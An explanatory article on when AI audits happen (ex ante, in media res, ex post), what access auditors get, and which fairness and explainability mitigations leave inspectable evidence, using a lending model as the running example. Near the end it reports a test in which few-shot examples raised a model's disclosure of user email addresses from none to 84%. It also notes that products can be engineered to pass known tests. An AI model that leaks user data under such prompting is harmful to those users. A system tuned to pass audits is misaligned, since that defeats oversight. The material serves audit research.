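# When AI audits take place: ex ante, in media res and ex post audits, and what each can inspect

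## What an AI audit is and the three times it can take place

In an AI audit, people separate from a system's builders assess that specific system against stated expectations, for the sake of accountability. The practice borrows from older kinds of audit in finance, health care and food safety. An audit can cover a whole product, such as software that ranks job applicants, or only the model inside the product or the data behind the model. Company staff, consultancies, regulators, journalists, academics and campaign groups all conduct audits. Some examine a system while its developers can still change almost anything, and others examine it as a finished product that many people already use.

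The difference matters because much of what developers do to a system is hard to infer from its behaviour. If a bank's lending model approves men and women at similar rates, an auditor who sees only the approvals cannot tell whether its developers removed a variable that indicates gender, gave some records extra weight in training, or did nothing to equalise the rates.

### What counts as an audit, and who counts as an insider

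*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, counts something as an audit only if it meets four conditions. First, the auditors must work separately from the engineers who built the system. They can work for the same company if it keeps them, or the audit process, apart from the engineering. This condition excludes a developer's own pre-release testing, however thorough, when the team that trained the model also runs the tests. Second, the audit must have a specific target, usually a system in real use, though an open-source component can stand in for a closed product. For example, one audit of the exam-monitoring software Proctorio examined OpenCV, the open-source software that Proctorio builds on. Third, the auditors must hold the target to some expectation, which can be as loose as a list of ethical principles or as exact as a numerical threshold. Fourth,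 the audit must aim at accountability, at least implicitly, which excludes much academic work, such as papers that study fairness in the abstract.

Before testing, auditors have to find out which harms to look for and settle on a standard. Afterwards, they have to get the results to people who can act on them.

Birhane and colleagues classify auditors as internal if they have a contractual relationship with the audited organisation and external if they do not. An outside firm that a company hires is therefore internal, contrary to ordinary usage. When the recruitment-software company HireVue hired the consultancy ORCAA, for example, HireVue commissioned the audit and defined its scope, which is the kind of control that a contract-based test identifies. External auditors choose their own targets and publish what they like, but they usually lack privileged access, and they lack legal protection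 if the company retaliates. A regulator also counts as external because it has no contract with the company, but it may have the legal power to demand records that journalists cannot get.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an older convention that instead classifies audits by who conducts them. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products. In a second-party audit, the other side of a contract examines them, such as a city buying the software or a firm the city hires. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body comes in specifically to audit, typically against existing standards. The paper's examples of third-party auditors are the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility, which Facebook engaged in 2018 to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when it examines a medical AI tool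 before it goes on sale. This convention does not count the work of journalists and academics as audits, although they have exposed many of the best-known failures of AI systems.

These vocabularies classify a hired consultancy differently. Birhane and colleagues call it internal. Raji and colleagues observe that some people would call it a third party but not external, because the company pays it. The *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023), by the US advocacy groups Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, classes contracted vendors as second-party auditors. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) classes recognised audit firms as external and keeps "internal" for an organisation's own team. A claim about whether external audits work therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition of "external" it uses.

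### Following one loan model

Suppose a lender wants software to decide which applicants get a loan. It collects ten years of repayment records and chooses which facts about an applicant the model may use. It trains several models on those records and picks one. It then lets the model decide applications in a few branches for three months, studies the results, adjusts the model and puts it back into the same branches. Finally, it starts using the model in all its branches.

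An ex ante audit happens before deployment, at any stage from data collection to the choice of model. The auditor of a lending model, for example, can ask why it uses postcodes or why the lender rejected a simpler model, while those decisions are still easy to reverse. She can run the model on old records, but she cannot observe its effects on applicants because the lender has not used it yet. Business for Social Responsibility did this type of audit for Google when it examined a celebrity face-recognition system before release.

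An in media res audit (Latin for "in the middle of things") takes place during the branch trial, while the lender is redesigning the model and redeploying it on a limited scale. The auditor can compare each version with the next to see what a change did. She has real decisions to examine, but not many.

An ex post audit takes place after a model has been widely adopted. The auditor now has many decisions to examine, but their outcomes reflect everything else that happened to borrowers as well as the model's effects. In *Regulating Algorithms*, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025) point out that the number of defaults depends on who applies and on the state of the economy as well as on the model. An auditor who counts bad loans after a recession may blame the lender for defaults the recession caused.

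In *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, a University of Tokyo study group (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023) notes that internal auditors can examine any phase of a system's life, from planning onwards, while external auditors mostly come in after development. The group suggests that external audits may need to cover the planning phase too, since an audit can also examine whether the lender should build such a system at all.

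### What the auditor can open

Audits also differ in how much of the system the auditor may inspect. With black-box access, she can only submit inputs and see outputs. For the loan model, she could submit invented applications that differ in one detail and compare the answers. White-box access lets her examine the model's internal parameters, the numbers set by training, so in a simple model she could see how much weight it gives to a postcode. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, add a grey-box level for trusted third parties, who assess documentation and run tests under controlled access. In their account, internal teams typically have white-box access, outside researchers and ordinary users have black-box access, and regulators fall between grey and white.

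Their white-box level also includes the training data and the development process. Keeping these separate is clearer, because the parameters of the finished loan model don't show which candidate models the lender rejected or why someone deleted a variable. That information might be in test logs, earlier versions and minutes of meetings, if anybody kept them.

Such records also let auditors examine stages of a system's life that ended before the audit began. Ema and colleagues expect auditors who arrive after release to work backwards, where necessary, through testing and development to planning. Verma and colleagues count documentation, traceable data and access to logs among the things that make a system auditable, but report that developers often regard this paperwork as optional and slow. The AI Now Institute's *FDA for AI* (2024), a memo from a panel of experts, adds that record-keeping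 inside firms provides "hooks" for enforcement after the fact. An ex post auditor with good records may therefore learn more about how a lender tried to make its model fair than an ex ante auditor who can only type in test applications.

Many fairness audits depend on a single figure, the impact ratio, which is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by that of the most favoured group. Suppose 1,000 men apply to the lender and it approves 600, or 60%, while 500 women apply and it approves 225, or 45%. The women's impact ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment regulation, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination.

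Anyone with the four counts can calculate this ratio without access to the model, but it isn't very informative unless it covers many decisions. If the branch trial had covered only 40 men and 20 women, the same rates would have meant loans for 24 men and 9 women. Approving one more woman would have raised the ratio from 0.75 to 0.83 and moved the lender across the threshold. The ratio also doesn't account for whether the applicants could repay.

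An audit's conclusion can depend on which measure it uses. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending in the US criminal justice system, had racial disparities in its false positives, the people it wrongly marked as likely to reoffend. The developer replied that the tool met a different standard, calibration, which requires a given score to correspond to the same risk for every group of defendants. Vadlamani and colleagues say the dispute shows that analysts can reach conflicting conclusions from the same data when nobody has specified the standard clearly.

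### Where the categories blur

Real development is less tidy than the lender's four steps. An applicant the model rejects during the branch trial goes without the loan, just like one it rejects a year later, so for her the system is already deployed. Gillis and colleagues concede that in their own scheme, iterative testing and small-scale evaluation make it hard to say where development stops and deployment starts. This complicates any rule that calls for scrutiny before the system affects people.

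Updates cause the same problem later on. Ema and colleagues explain that AI systems change often because models lose accuracy as the data shift, and that a change of any size can send the system back through planning, development and testing. If version three stays in use while version four is being developed, an audit during that time is ex post for version three and ex ante for version four. Some models learn continuously and have no clear versions. The same loan application may get one answer before additional training and another after it, so an auditor's finding can be out of date by the time anyone relies on it. It helps to apply the ex ante or ex post label to a particular version and scale of use rather than to the product.

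Authors also divide the timeline differently. Gillis and colleagues reserve "ex-ante" for the time before training and call the time between training and deployment "ex-interim". An inspection of the lender's finished but unreleased model is therefore ex ante in one scheme and ex-interim in the other. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, take their terms from business accounting. They use "audit" for an examination of outcomes, mainly after deployment, and "assurance" for an examination of both outcomes and the process behind them throughout the system's life.

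| Authors | Before training | Trained, not released | Limited trial | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birhane and colleagues | ex ante | ex ante | in media res | ex post |
| Gillis and colleagues | ex-ante | ex-interim | no separate term | ex-post |
| Vadlamani and colleagues | no separate term | pre-deployment evaluation | no separate term | post-deployment auditing |
| Kim and colleagues | assurance | assurance | assurance | assurance, including most audits |

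### The 2024 survey and its claims about timing

Birhane and colleagues drew up their categories to review what auditors do in practice. They gathered 341 academic audit studies published from 2018 to 2022, finding most by searching computing conference proceedings by hand and the rest by keyword search. They left out economics, sociology and general science journals such as *Nature*. Outside academia, they looked at six kinds of practitioner: civil society, journalism, government, law firms, consulting agencies, and companies that publish audit reports on themselves. For these, they used websites, audit reports and similar documents to record each audit's setting, methods and any resulting changes.

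The academic material is a broad sample. The rest is a set of chosen examples, which can show that something happens but give little evidence of how often. These examples include two news outlets, six civil-society organisations, three law firms and three consultancies. The only two government bodies are the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency.

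The ICO and NIST publish guidelines that mention steps in model development, such as measures to make a model fairer or easier to explain. Birhane and colleagues infer in their survey that the guidelines apply to ex ante and in media res audits as well as to ex post ones. This is reasonable but does not necessarily follow, since advice about a training-stage measure could equally help someone who reads the records years later.

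The survey also reports that when government bodies do the auditing themselves, they tend to do it externally and ex post, "separate from formal corporate participation". This generalisation is based on only two agencies. The survey also mentions that organisations can ask the ICO to audit them, which looks very much like corporate participation.

The third and most contentious claim is that an audit's effect does not depend mainly on its timing or the type of auditor. The audit's goal, target, design, scope and communication can matter much more.

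### Does it matter when the audit happens?

That third claim responds to several policy proposals. By the start of 2023, a growing number of people were calling for regulators to examine AI before it reached the market, according to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). Their model was often the FDA, which requires drug companies to show that a drug is safe and effective before they can sell it.

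The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) makes the case in detail. The institute, a British research body, interviewed 20 experts and reviewed the literature to see whether the FDA's approach would suit foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build their products. It concluded that these models are at least as complex as the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices, and more novel. A flaw in one model can spread to all the products built on it, and the obvious time to stop it is before release. The institute therefore recommended an approval gate with mandatory third-party audits, and asked regulators to consider supervised trials in real-world conditions.

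It acknowledged several drawbacks. Compliance costs could favour the large companies that already dominate. The FDA mostly judges a device for a narrow use, but a general-purpose model has no such limit, so some risks would need more monitoring after release. Regulators might also come to depend on the industry for expertise.

Accountable Tech, AI Now, and EPIC argued more bluntly that companies should have to prove their systems are not harmful, instead of leaving underfunded agencies and injured users to prove harm or relying on "post-market auditing". They noted that only about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials wins approval. A developer facing similar odds would know from the start that its product might never be sold. Like the earlier proposal, theirs included checks after deployment, in the form of yearly independent audits with full access to data.

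Many of the most consequential behaviours of AI systems emerge only in use, according to Vadlamani and colleagues. Companies can also engineer a product to pass a known test, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions.

Birhane and colleagues raise a different objection, that the people who see a system early are mostly internal auditors, and early access brings its own obstacles. Internal auditors may fail to persuade the colleagues who would have to act. They risk retaliation and censorship, they have conflicts of interest, and their scope may end up too narrow to be useful. Raji and colleagues cite Google, which dismissed researchers from its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, and Facebook, which reportedly suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. HireVue commissioned its audit but announced changes only after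 EPIC had filed a formal complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission.

Outsiders working ex post have sometimes done better. Journalists had the most impactful results of any group in the survey, and they typically work ex post and without a contract. Foxglove, a non-profit law firm, helped to reverse the English exams regulator's use of an algorithm to set A-level grades. But companies can withhold information from external auditors, attack their methods or ignore them.

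These cases show that a late audit can have a large effect and an early insider's warning almost none, but they don't establish that timing is a minor factor. Birhane and colleagues did not compare early and late audits of similar systems, and since early auditors are mostly internal and late ones mostly external, it is hard to separate the effect of timing from that of the auditor's position. Advocates of approval before release also want to prevent harm, while Birhane and colleagues ask whether an audit leads to accountability, which an ex post audit can achieve after the harm is done. Early audits are also underrepresented in the evidence, because companies rarely publish what their internal audit teams find about particular products. If an auditor persuades a lender to drop a bad model before launch, a survey of published audits will usually miss it.

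## Fairness and explainability measures in development, and the evidence they leave

Developers can try to reduce differences between groups through fairness mitigations, which change the data before training, the training objective, or how the model's outputs are handled afterwards. An auditor has to know where to look for these changes, because a reweighted dataset, an extra term in the training code and a lower cut-off score leave traces in different files, often held by different teams. Auditors also have to know where to look for explainability measures, which developers use to try to show why a system gave a particular output.

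The UK's ICO (2023) published a long list of such measures in *Fairness in the AI lifecycle*, an annex to its guidance on AI and data protection. The list covers eight stages, from framing the problem to retiring the system. The ICO warns that none of the techniques is a "silver bullet" and that choosing among them takes trial and error. An auditor should therefore expect a developer to have tried several techniques, and she may learn as much from the abandoned ones as from the one the developer kept.

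### Changing the data

Deleting a variable such as gender is the simplest mitigation, but it often fails because other variables carry much of the same information. The ICO's *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?*, another part of the guidance, gives the example of a model that uses working hours to recommend redundancies. In a sector where more women than men work part-time, the model may end up discriminating by gender. Some proxies are obscure. The ICO also imagines a lending model that penalises people with dyslexia because it favours applicants who use capital letters correctly.

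An ex ante auditor with the training data can look for proxies, for instance by trying to predict gender from the remaining variables. If she succeeds, deleting gender may have achieved little. In a limited trial, she can compare the old and new versions to see whether approvals changed after the lender removed the variable. Years later, a list of the model's inputs will confirm that gender isn't among them, but it won't show whether the lender ever had the variable or checked the others for proxies.

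Developers can also add records for an underrepresented group, remove records they suspect reflect past prejudice, or change the labels, the recorded outcomes that the model learns to predict. The ICO gives the example of a bank whose past borrowers were mostly men. A model trained on the bank's data fits men's repayment patterns best, so it may underrate women even if the women in the data repaid more reliably. Adding more records of women could then improve both accuracy and fairness. Relabelling is more drastic because it replaces what happened with what the developer thinks should have happened. To judge any of these changes, an auditor has to compare the altered dataset with the original, which is impossible if the developer has overwritten it.

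Reweighting keeps every record and label but makes some records count for more than others in training. Suppose the lender also wants software to pick out applications for a fraud check. It has 1,000 past applications, of which staff flagged 350. Group A made 400 of them and staff flagged 200, or 50%. Group B made 600 and staff flagged 150, or 25%. The lender gives each combination of group *g* and outcome *y* the weight

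w(g, y) = P(g) × P(y) ÷ P(g, y)

Here P(g) is the group's share of all cases, P(y) is the outcome's share, and P(g, y) is the share of cases with both. P(g) × P(y) is the share the combination would have if group and outcome were unrelated. For group A's flagged cases, the weight is 0.40 × 0.35 ÷ 0.20 = 0.70.

| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, flagged | 200 | 0.70 | 140 |
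| Group A, not flagged | 200 | 1.30 | 260 |
| Group B, flagged | 150 | 1.40 | 210 |
| Group B, not flagged | 450 | 0.87 | 390 |

In the weighted data, the flag rate is 35% for both groups, with 140 out of 400 flagged in group A and 210 out of 600 in group B. During training, a mistake on one of B's flagged cases now counts twice as much as a mistake on one of A's.

Equal rates in the weighted data do not guarantee equal rates from the trained model, because the model predicts from applicants' details, which may differ between the groups. Suppose the only detail it uses is whether someone moved house in the past year. In group A, 240 people had moved and staff had flagged 160 of them. In group B, 180 had moved and staff had flagged 90. With the weights applied, the flag rate is 57% among people who moved and 19% among everyone else. If the software flags anyone whose estimated chance is above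 50%, it flags everyone who moved, which is 60% of group A and 30% of group B. Without the weights, the two estimates would have been 60% and 17%, and the software would have flagged the same people.

Real models use many more details, and reweighting can narrow the gap between groups. But the example shows why an auditor who sees only decisions may be unable to tell whether a lender reweighted its data. White-box access to the finished model isn't enough either, because the model does not store the weights given to training cases.

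An ex ante auditor with the training data can recompute the training examples' weights in minutes. She also needs the training code or logs to confirm that the lender used those weights, and a second model trained without them to measure their effect. A limited trial lets her compare the two models on real applicants, as when Amsterdam tried out a reweighted welfare-fraud model. An ex post auditor depends on the lender having kept the original data, the weights and the code.

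### Changing what the training aims at

Training is a search for the parameters that give the lowest loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. A developer can add a penalty for differences between groups:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × difference between groups

The developer chooses λ, which sets how much fairness counts against accuracy. Suppose a lender has two candidate models. The first has a prediction loss of 0.10 and a difference between groups of 0.20, and the second has a loss of 0.12 and a difference of 0.05. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 0.120 and 0.125, so the lender chooses the first model, as it would with no penalty. If λ is 0.2, the totals are 0.14 and 0.13, so it chooses the second, fairer model. A lender that set λ at 0.1 could truthfully tell an auditor that it trained with a fairness penalty, even though the penalty did not affect its choice.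 The auditor needs to know the value of λ and, ideally, the results for the other values the lender tried.

She also has to ask which difference the penalty measures. The ICO uses a loan example to explain two common choices. Equality of opportunity requires that people who will repay have the same chance of a favourable prediction, whatever their group. Equalised odds, as statisticians usually define it, also requires that people who will default have the same chance of a favourable prediction in every group. The annex's extra condition is instead that people who will repay have the same chance, in every group, of being wrongly predicted to default. This repeats the first condition, because if 80% of future repayers in each group get a correct prediction, 20% in each group get a wrong one. An auditor who followed the annex's wording would test only equality of opportunity while believing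 she had tested equalised odds.

Both measures are easier to check before release than afterwards. The ICO points out that a lender never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. Once the model makes all the decisions, outcomes are known only for applicants it approved, so an ex post auditor cannot work out how often it rejected good borrowers. An ex ante auditor can run the model on the lender's ten years of repayment records and see whom it would have rejected. Those records are incomplete too, because they cover only people the lender's staff approved.

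The ICO reports that researchers have found that a model can meet a fairness target on its training data and miss it on new cases. It also cautions that four-year-old test data may not represent the setting in which a system will operate. An ex ante auditor therefore needs recent cases that the developer did not use in training. A limited trial supplies new applicants, and if the lender retrains the model with a different λ between versions, the auditor can see how the change affected them.

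After release, an auditor cannot determine the penalty from the model's outputs or parameters. The parameters are the end product of the search, and in the example above a λ of 0.1 produces the same model as no penalty. To learn how hard the lender tried, the auditor needs the training code and the results for the settings the lender rejected. Much the same evidence matters in a search for alternative models, such as the one an outside monitor carried out at the US lender Upstart.

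Some of these techniques use protected characteristics, such as sex or race, only during training, while others also need them in live use. If the live system takes the applicant's sex as an input, an auditor can run a black-box test by submitting the same application twice with only that entry changed. This test will show no difference if sex was used only in training, however much the penalty altered the model.

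### Changing the outputs

The last chance to intervene comes after the model has produced a score. Suppose the lender approves anyone who scores 60 or more. As in the earlier example, 600 of 1,000 men and 225 of 500 women are approved, an impact ratio of 0.75. If 50 more women scored between 55 and 59, a cut-off of 55 for women would raise their approvals to 275, or 55%, and the ratio to 0.92. Approving just 15 more women would be enough to reach the four-fifths mark of 0.8.

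Separate cut-offs treat people differently because of their group, which can itself be unlawful. The ICO warns that algorithmic fairness techniques do not necessarily align with UK non-discrimination law and may contradict it. An auditor who finds separate cut-offs may therefore have found both a successful mitigation and a legal problem. Equalising approvals in a credit model can also increase total errors.

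Changing a model's outputs suits organisations that buy their models, because it does not require the training data. A buyer can move thresholds or combine the outputs of several models that are biased in different directions. The ICO suggests that buyers ask the vendor which demographic groups were in the training data, what bias the vendor found and what fairness tests it ran. If the answers are inadequate, the buyer may have to negotiate better terms. An auditor of the buyer can read whatever the vendor supplied, but has no direct access to the vendor's training records unless the contract or the law provides it.

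The cut-off is usually set in the software that turns a score into a decision, so an auditor with white-box access to the model could examine every parameter and miss it. Ex ante, she should ask for the decision software's settings. A limited trial is the best time to measure the cut-off's effect, because the lender can change it without retraining the model, so that only the threshold differs. Ex post, black-box tests with paired applications may reveal separate cut-offs if gender is an input. To learn what the cut-offs were two years ago, she needs a log of the settings.

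### Readable models and added explanations

*Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms* (Akula and Garibay, 2021) distinguishes models that are understandable by design from methods that explain any model's results afterwards. A points-based scorecard is understandable by design. If it awards 20 points for a steady job and deducts 15 for a missed payment, anyone can add up an applicant's score. A lender that prefers a more complicated model can attach a tool that lists the main reasons for a refusal, such as missed payments and a short employment history, but these explanations can misstate how the model reached its decision.

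An auditor with white-box access can confirm at any time that a scorecard matches the lender's description, without seeing the lender's development records. With only black-box access, she can still check a published points table by changing one entry in an invented application and seeing whether the score changes by the stated amount. A readable design is therefore easier to verify after development than a reweighted dataset or a training penalty. But the lender's reasons for choosing that design appear only in the development records, so they are no easier to verify.

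Added explanations need more testing. According to Akula and Garibay, an auditor can check whether explanations are correct if she can query the model with real inputs and knows the real outcomes. If she can also change the model's settings, she can test whether the explanations stay stable. After release she can run these tests on the version in use, but an explanation that an applicant received last year may have come from a model that no longer exists. Checking that explanation requires the old version and a log of what the applicant was told.

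A limited trial can show how explanations affect the staff who read them. The ICO warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too readily, and recommends logging each time a reviewer overrides the system. Suppose a lender shows explanations to loan officers in half its branches. If those officers override the model less often than their colleagues, even when it is wrong, the explanations have made them too trusting. An auditor could not have learned this from the model before the trial.

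The ICO's *How do we ensure fairness in AI?* (2023) separates outcome-based explanations, which clarify a particular decision, from process-based ones, which demonstrate good practice throughout design and use. If a lender tells a customer "we refused you because of two missed payments", the explanation is outcome-based, and an auditor can test it against the model. An auditor can't use the model to confirm a process-based explanation, such as the lender's statement that it checked its training data for bias.

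The table sets out the evidence for each measure at each time.

| Measure | Ex ante | In media res | Ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a variable | Training data: search for proxies | Old and new versions: compare decisions | Input list confirms the absence; reasons and proxy tests visible later if the developer kept records |
| Reweighting | Training data and code: recompute the weights | Versions with and without weights: compare group rates | Not visible in outputs; visible later if the developer kept data, weights and code |
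| Fairness penalty | Training code and results for each λ | Versions with different λ: compare group rates and errors | Not visible in outputs; visible later if the developer kept code and logs |
| Separate cut-offs | Settings of the decision software | Same model before and after a change | Sometimes visible in outputs; past settings visible later if the developer kept logs |
| Readable model | Parameters | Parameters, and observation of staff | Visible in parameters, partly in outputs; reasons for the choice visible later if the developer kept records |
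| Added explanations | Model and explanation tool, on test cases | The same, plus logs of overrides | Current version open to testing; past explanations visible later if the developer kept old versions and logs |

### Does guidance for developers imply early audits?

Official guidance is one reason developers might keep such records. Birhane and colleagues also inferred from this guidance that the ICO and NIST guidelines apply to early audits as well as late ones. The current texts support only part of this inference.

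The ICO wrote its annex mainly for engineers and decision-makers. It advises them to decide on and document their approach to bias at the very start, record which data sources and variables they rule out, justify their choice of fairness metrics, and test their measures at the design stage. A lender that did all this would have extensive records before it approved any loans, and an ex ante auditor could work from them.

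The ICO's audit toolkit supports the inference better. One of the controls in its *Discrimination and bias* is that an organisation has tested for discriminatory outputs, documented the results and mitigated the problems before deciding to go live. The ICO's suggestions for meeting its expectations include adjusting the training data, adding constraints during training and intervening in the outputs. The toolkit therefore covers work done before release, but an auditor can check the control three years after launch from a dated test report. Birhane and colleagues describe regulators' audits as more procedural than substantive. A procedural audit compares an organisation's records with the requirements, so it can take place at any time.

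The advice also varies in force. When the ICO updated its guidance in 2023, Inside Global Tech's *UK ICO Updates Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* (2023) described it as "not legally binding", though a useful indication of how the regulator might apply the law. Rijo (2026) explains in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the ICO uses "must", "should" and "could" to separate legal requirements from good practice. Under the annex, developers who create new variables from personal data *must* consider whether these are proxies for protected characteristics, and organisations *must* give people a simple way to contest unfair decisions. They *should* also document their approach to bias. Much of the paperwork that an auditor of fairness mitigations would want is therefore good practice rather than a legal requirement.

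British law may soon give the advice more weight. Regulations that came into force in May 2026 require the Information Commissioner to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. According to Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), courts will have to take the finished code into account and the ICO will have to consider it in enforcement, but the regulations place no new obligations on businesses. The law firm does not expect the code to take effect before 2027. The ICO has marked its chapter on fairness as under review, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the new guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming" on 13 November 2026. The code could make it legally riskier for companies to keep poor records, but we don't yet know whether it will say when anyone should inspect them.

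NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (*AI RMF 1.0*) is broader and has less legal force. It lists explainability and interpretability, and fairness with harmful biases managed, among the characteristics of a trustworthy system. The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Governing applies at every stage of risk management, while organisations can apply the other three to particular systems at particular stages, including development. But NIST cannot enforce the framework, and Birhane and colleagues note that developers and vendors are only encouraged to follow it.

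The US text is also under revision. The White House ordered changes to it in the July 2025 AI plan. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a summary by the compliance site RiskTemplate, reported in March 2026 that no version 1.1 had appeared as a single document, that the four functions remained, and that the framework still called for an evaluation of fairness and bias. Because this is a vendor's summary, it is weaker evidence than a statement from NIST.

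Such guidance creates something to inspect before release, but it does not oblige anyone to inspect it then or give anyone the power to do so. An auditor gets early access through a contract, an invitation or a statute. Data-protection law could in principle provide that access, because the ICO counts collecting personal data as processing, so the law applies before training begins. But the possibility of inspection before release applies mostly to internal auditors, whose practice, according to Birhane and colleagues, the two agencies' guidelines mainly inform.

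### What outputs alone can reveal

An auditor without records has to work from the system's behaviour, and what she can learn depends on what else she can see. Akula and Garibay divide access into seven levels. At the lowest, process access, she cannot use the system and relies on checklists about how its developers built it. At the second, she can query the model with invented inputs. The third gives her the real inputs, so she can compare how often each group gets a favourable result. The fourth adds the real outcomes, so she can also compare error rates and build alternative models. At the fifth, she can change the model's settings and retrain it without knowing what type of model it is. The sixth adds the training objective, so she can study the trade-off between accuracy and bias. The seventh, which they call white-box access, adds the architecture and everything else about the model.

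Akula and Garibay propose this scheme but did not test it by running the same audit at each level. It still helps in working out what the checks described above would require. An auditor needs roughly the fifth level, where she can retrain the model, to find out what reweighting achieved, and the sixth to examine a fairness penalty. Akula and Garibay think a developer could offer retraining to external auditors through an interface that keeps the model's design secret, with little risk to the company's intellectual property.

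Their ranking is less convincing at the bottom. They consider process access most suitable for low-risk systems, because the auditor cannot test anything herself. But this overlooks what she can learn from development records about the mitigations the lender tried and dropped. Casper and co-authors handled this better in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They treated documentation, code, data and internal test results as a separate kind of access, which they called "outside-the-box", and argued that auditors need it in addition to white-box access. They wrote that white-box access allows stronger attacks on a model and a closer study of its workings than queries alone.

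More recent work shows how much the result of a black-box test depends on the prompts. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) uses published benchmark results to grade an early version of GPT-4 on whether it would disclose email addresses that a user had entered. Asked directly, it disclosed none. When the prompt included one example of a model giving away such data, the disclosure rate rose to 51%, and with three examples it reached 84%. An auditor who stopped after the first test would have reported that the system was safe. All three tests used only inputs and outputs, so black-box access was enough to find the fault, provided that the auditor thought to include such examples in the prompt.

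The three researchers work for Eticas, a firm that sells audits, and they keep most of their grading thresholds private. In their method, an auditor determines the data and the depth of access separately for each audit. Two systems could therefore receive the same grade after very different degrees of inspection, so a reader would need to know how much access the auditor had to each system before comparing their grades.

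An auditor can learn little about a system's fairness from its outputs without knowing who belongs to which group. Companies often don't hold that information, and data-protection law restricts its collection. The ICO describes an employer that wants to know whether its CV-scoring system disadvantages applicants of certain religions. The system does not use religion, so the employer has to ask a sample of applicants about their beliefs, and it needs a specific legal basis to do so. A journalist who had only anonymous scores could not run this test.

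Even with group data, a single overall figure can hide differences between groups. A face-recognition system with a 10% error rate might be wrong for 8% of 900 people in the majority and 28% of 100 people in a minority. The ICO therefore recommends separate evaluations for each group and for people who belong to more than one, such as black women. Each division leaves fewer cases per group, so an ex post audit, which has more cases to draw on, is better suited to these evaluations than an audit during a limited trial.

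Late audits have their own weakness, because a system's users change over time. In the fraud-check example, the software flagged everyone who had moved house, including 180 of the 600 people in group B. If new housing led 300 of the next 600 to move, B's flag rate would rise from 30% to 50% with no change to the model. The ICO calls this kind of change in the mix of inputs covariate drift, and advises organisations to keep monitoring performance across groups after deployment. An ex post auditor who finds a gap between groups can tell whether a mitigation failed from the start or stopped working later only if the lender recorded each group's flag rate at launch.

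## AI developers: from internal checks before release to resident outside assessors

A company can make sure such records exist by having its own auditors collect them while engineers are still building the system. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), a group of nine, eight of whom worked at Google, set out a way to do this in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. They pointed out that outsiders usually examine a system only after it has affected people, and that companies often withhold training data and unfinished models from them as trade secrets. An internal team can see both before launch, while the company can still abandon the product.

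### An internal audit in five stages

Much of the AI framework's method comes from aerospace and medicine. US law, for example, requires makers of medical devices to keep a file showing how they designed, tested and changed each device. The framework has five stages, and each one produces documents.

| Stage | Main documents |
|---|---|
| Scoping | Product requirements and a statement of principles from the product team; an ethical review and a social impact assessment from the auditors |
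| Mapping | A map of the people involved, an overview of the system, findings from interviews, and the start of a list of possible failures |
| Collecting artifacts | The auditors' checklist, plus the product team's model cards and datasheets |
| Testing | Test results and a chart that rates each risk by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | A final risk analysis, a plan for fixing problems, a design history file and a summary report |

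In one hypothetical example, a client asks a consulting firm, Company X, for software to screen for child abuse. During scoping, the auditors read the plans and ask whom the software could hurt. A bad model could lead to a child's death or break up a family, so they know from the start that the stakes are high.

In the mapping stage, they interview the engineers and list the ways the software could fail. False alarms would overwhelm staff and might separate families that could have recovered. Missed cases might leave children injured or dead. The interviews are meant to bring out choices that the model's accuracy figures don't reveal, such as which of these errors to tolerate more.

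The auditors then check that the paperwork is complete. A model card describes what a model is for, how the team built it and how well it works for different groups. A datasheet describes what the data contain and how they were collected. If a document is missing, the auditors can write it themselves or make the product team write it, but a reason written down months after a decision is weaker evidence than one written at the time.

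In the testing stage, the auditors run profiles of varied families through the software to see whether it has learned to associate race or poverty with abuse. Finally, they compare the results with the firm's principles and work with the engineers on a plan to fix what they found. Management can use the plan to decide whether to launch. The authors suggest that the firm in this example might delay or cancel the project, because the team may be unable to make the fixes such a dangerous use requires.

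The paper's other example ends better. Company X can approve a smile detector for photo booths after training a new version on more varied faces and letting customers choose whether to switch it on. However, the paper appears to swap two figures when it describes the photographs in the training data as 85.8% darker-skinned and 14.2% lighter-skinned. An auditor who trusted those figures would expect the detector to do worst on the wrong group. A checklist would not catch the error, because the datasheet exists and is complete.

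Both projects are invented, so they don't show whether a real company would drop a profitable product on its auditors' advice. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share the interests of the organisation they audit, and warn that audits can become reputation management. They also don't specify how close to equal a model's performance across groups has to be. Two of those colleagues, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, later left Google in the research dispute mentioned earlier.

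The design history file may be the most useful part of the framework for other auditors. It is supposed to let a reader reconstruct the main development decisions, including those about fairness mitigations. An ex post auditor still needs the company's permission, or a legal power, to read it.

### What BSR examined for Google

In 2019 Google hired an outside organisation, Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), to assess the human rights risks of a planned service that recognises celebrities in films and other professional footage. BSR considered how customers might misuse the service and whose rights it could affect, including the rights to privacy and freedom from discrimination.

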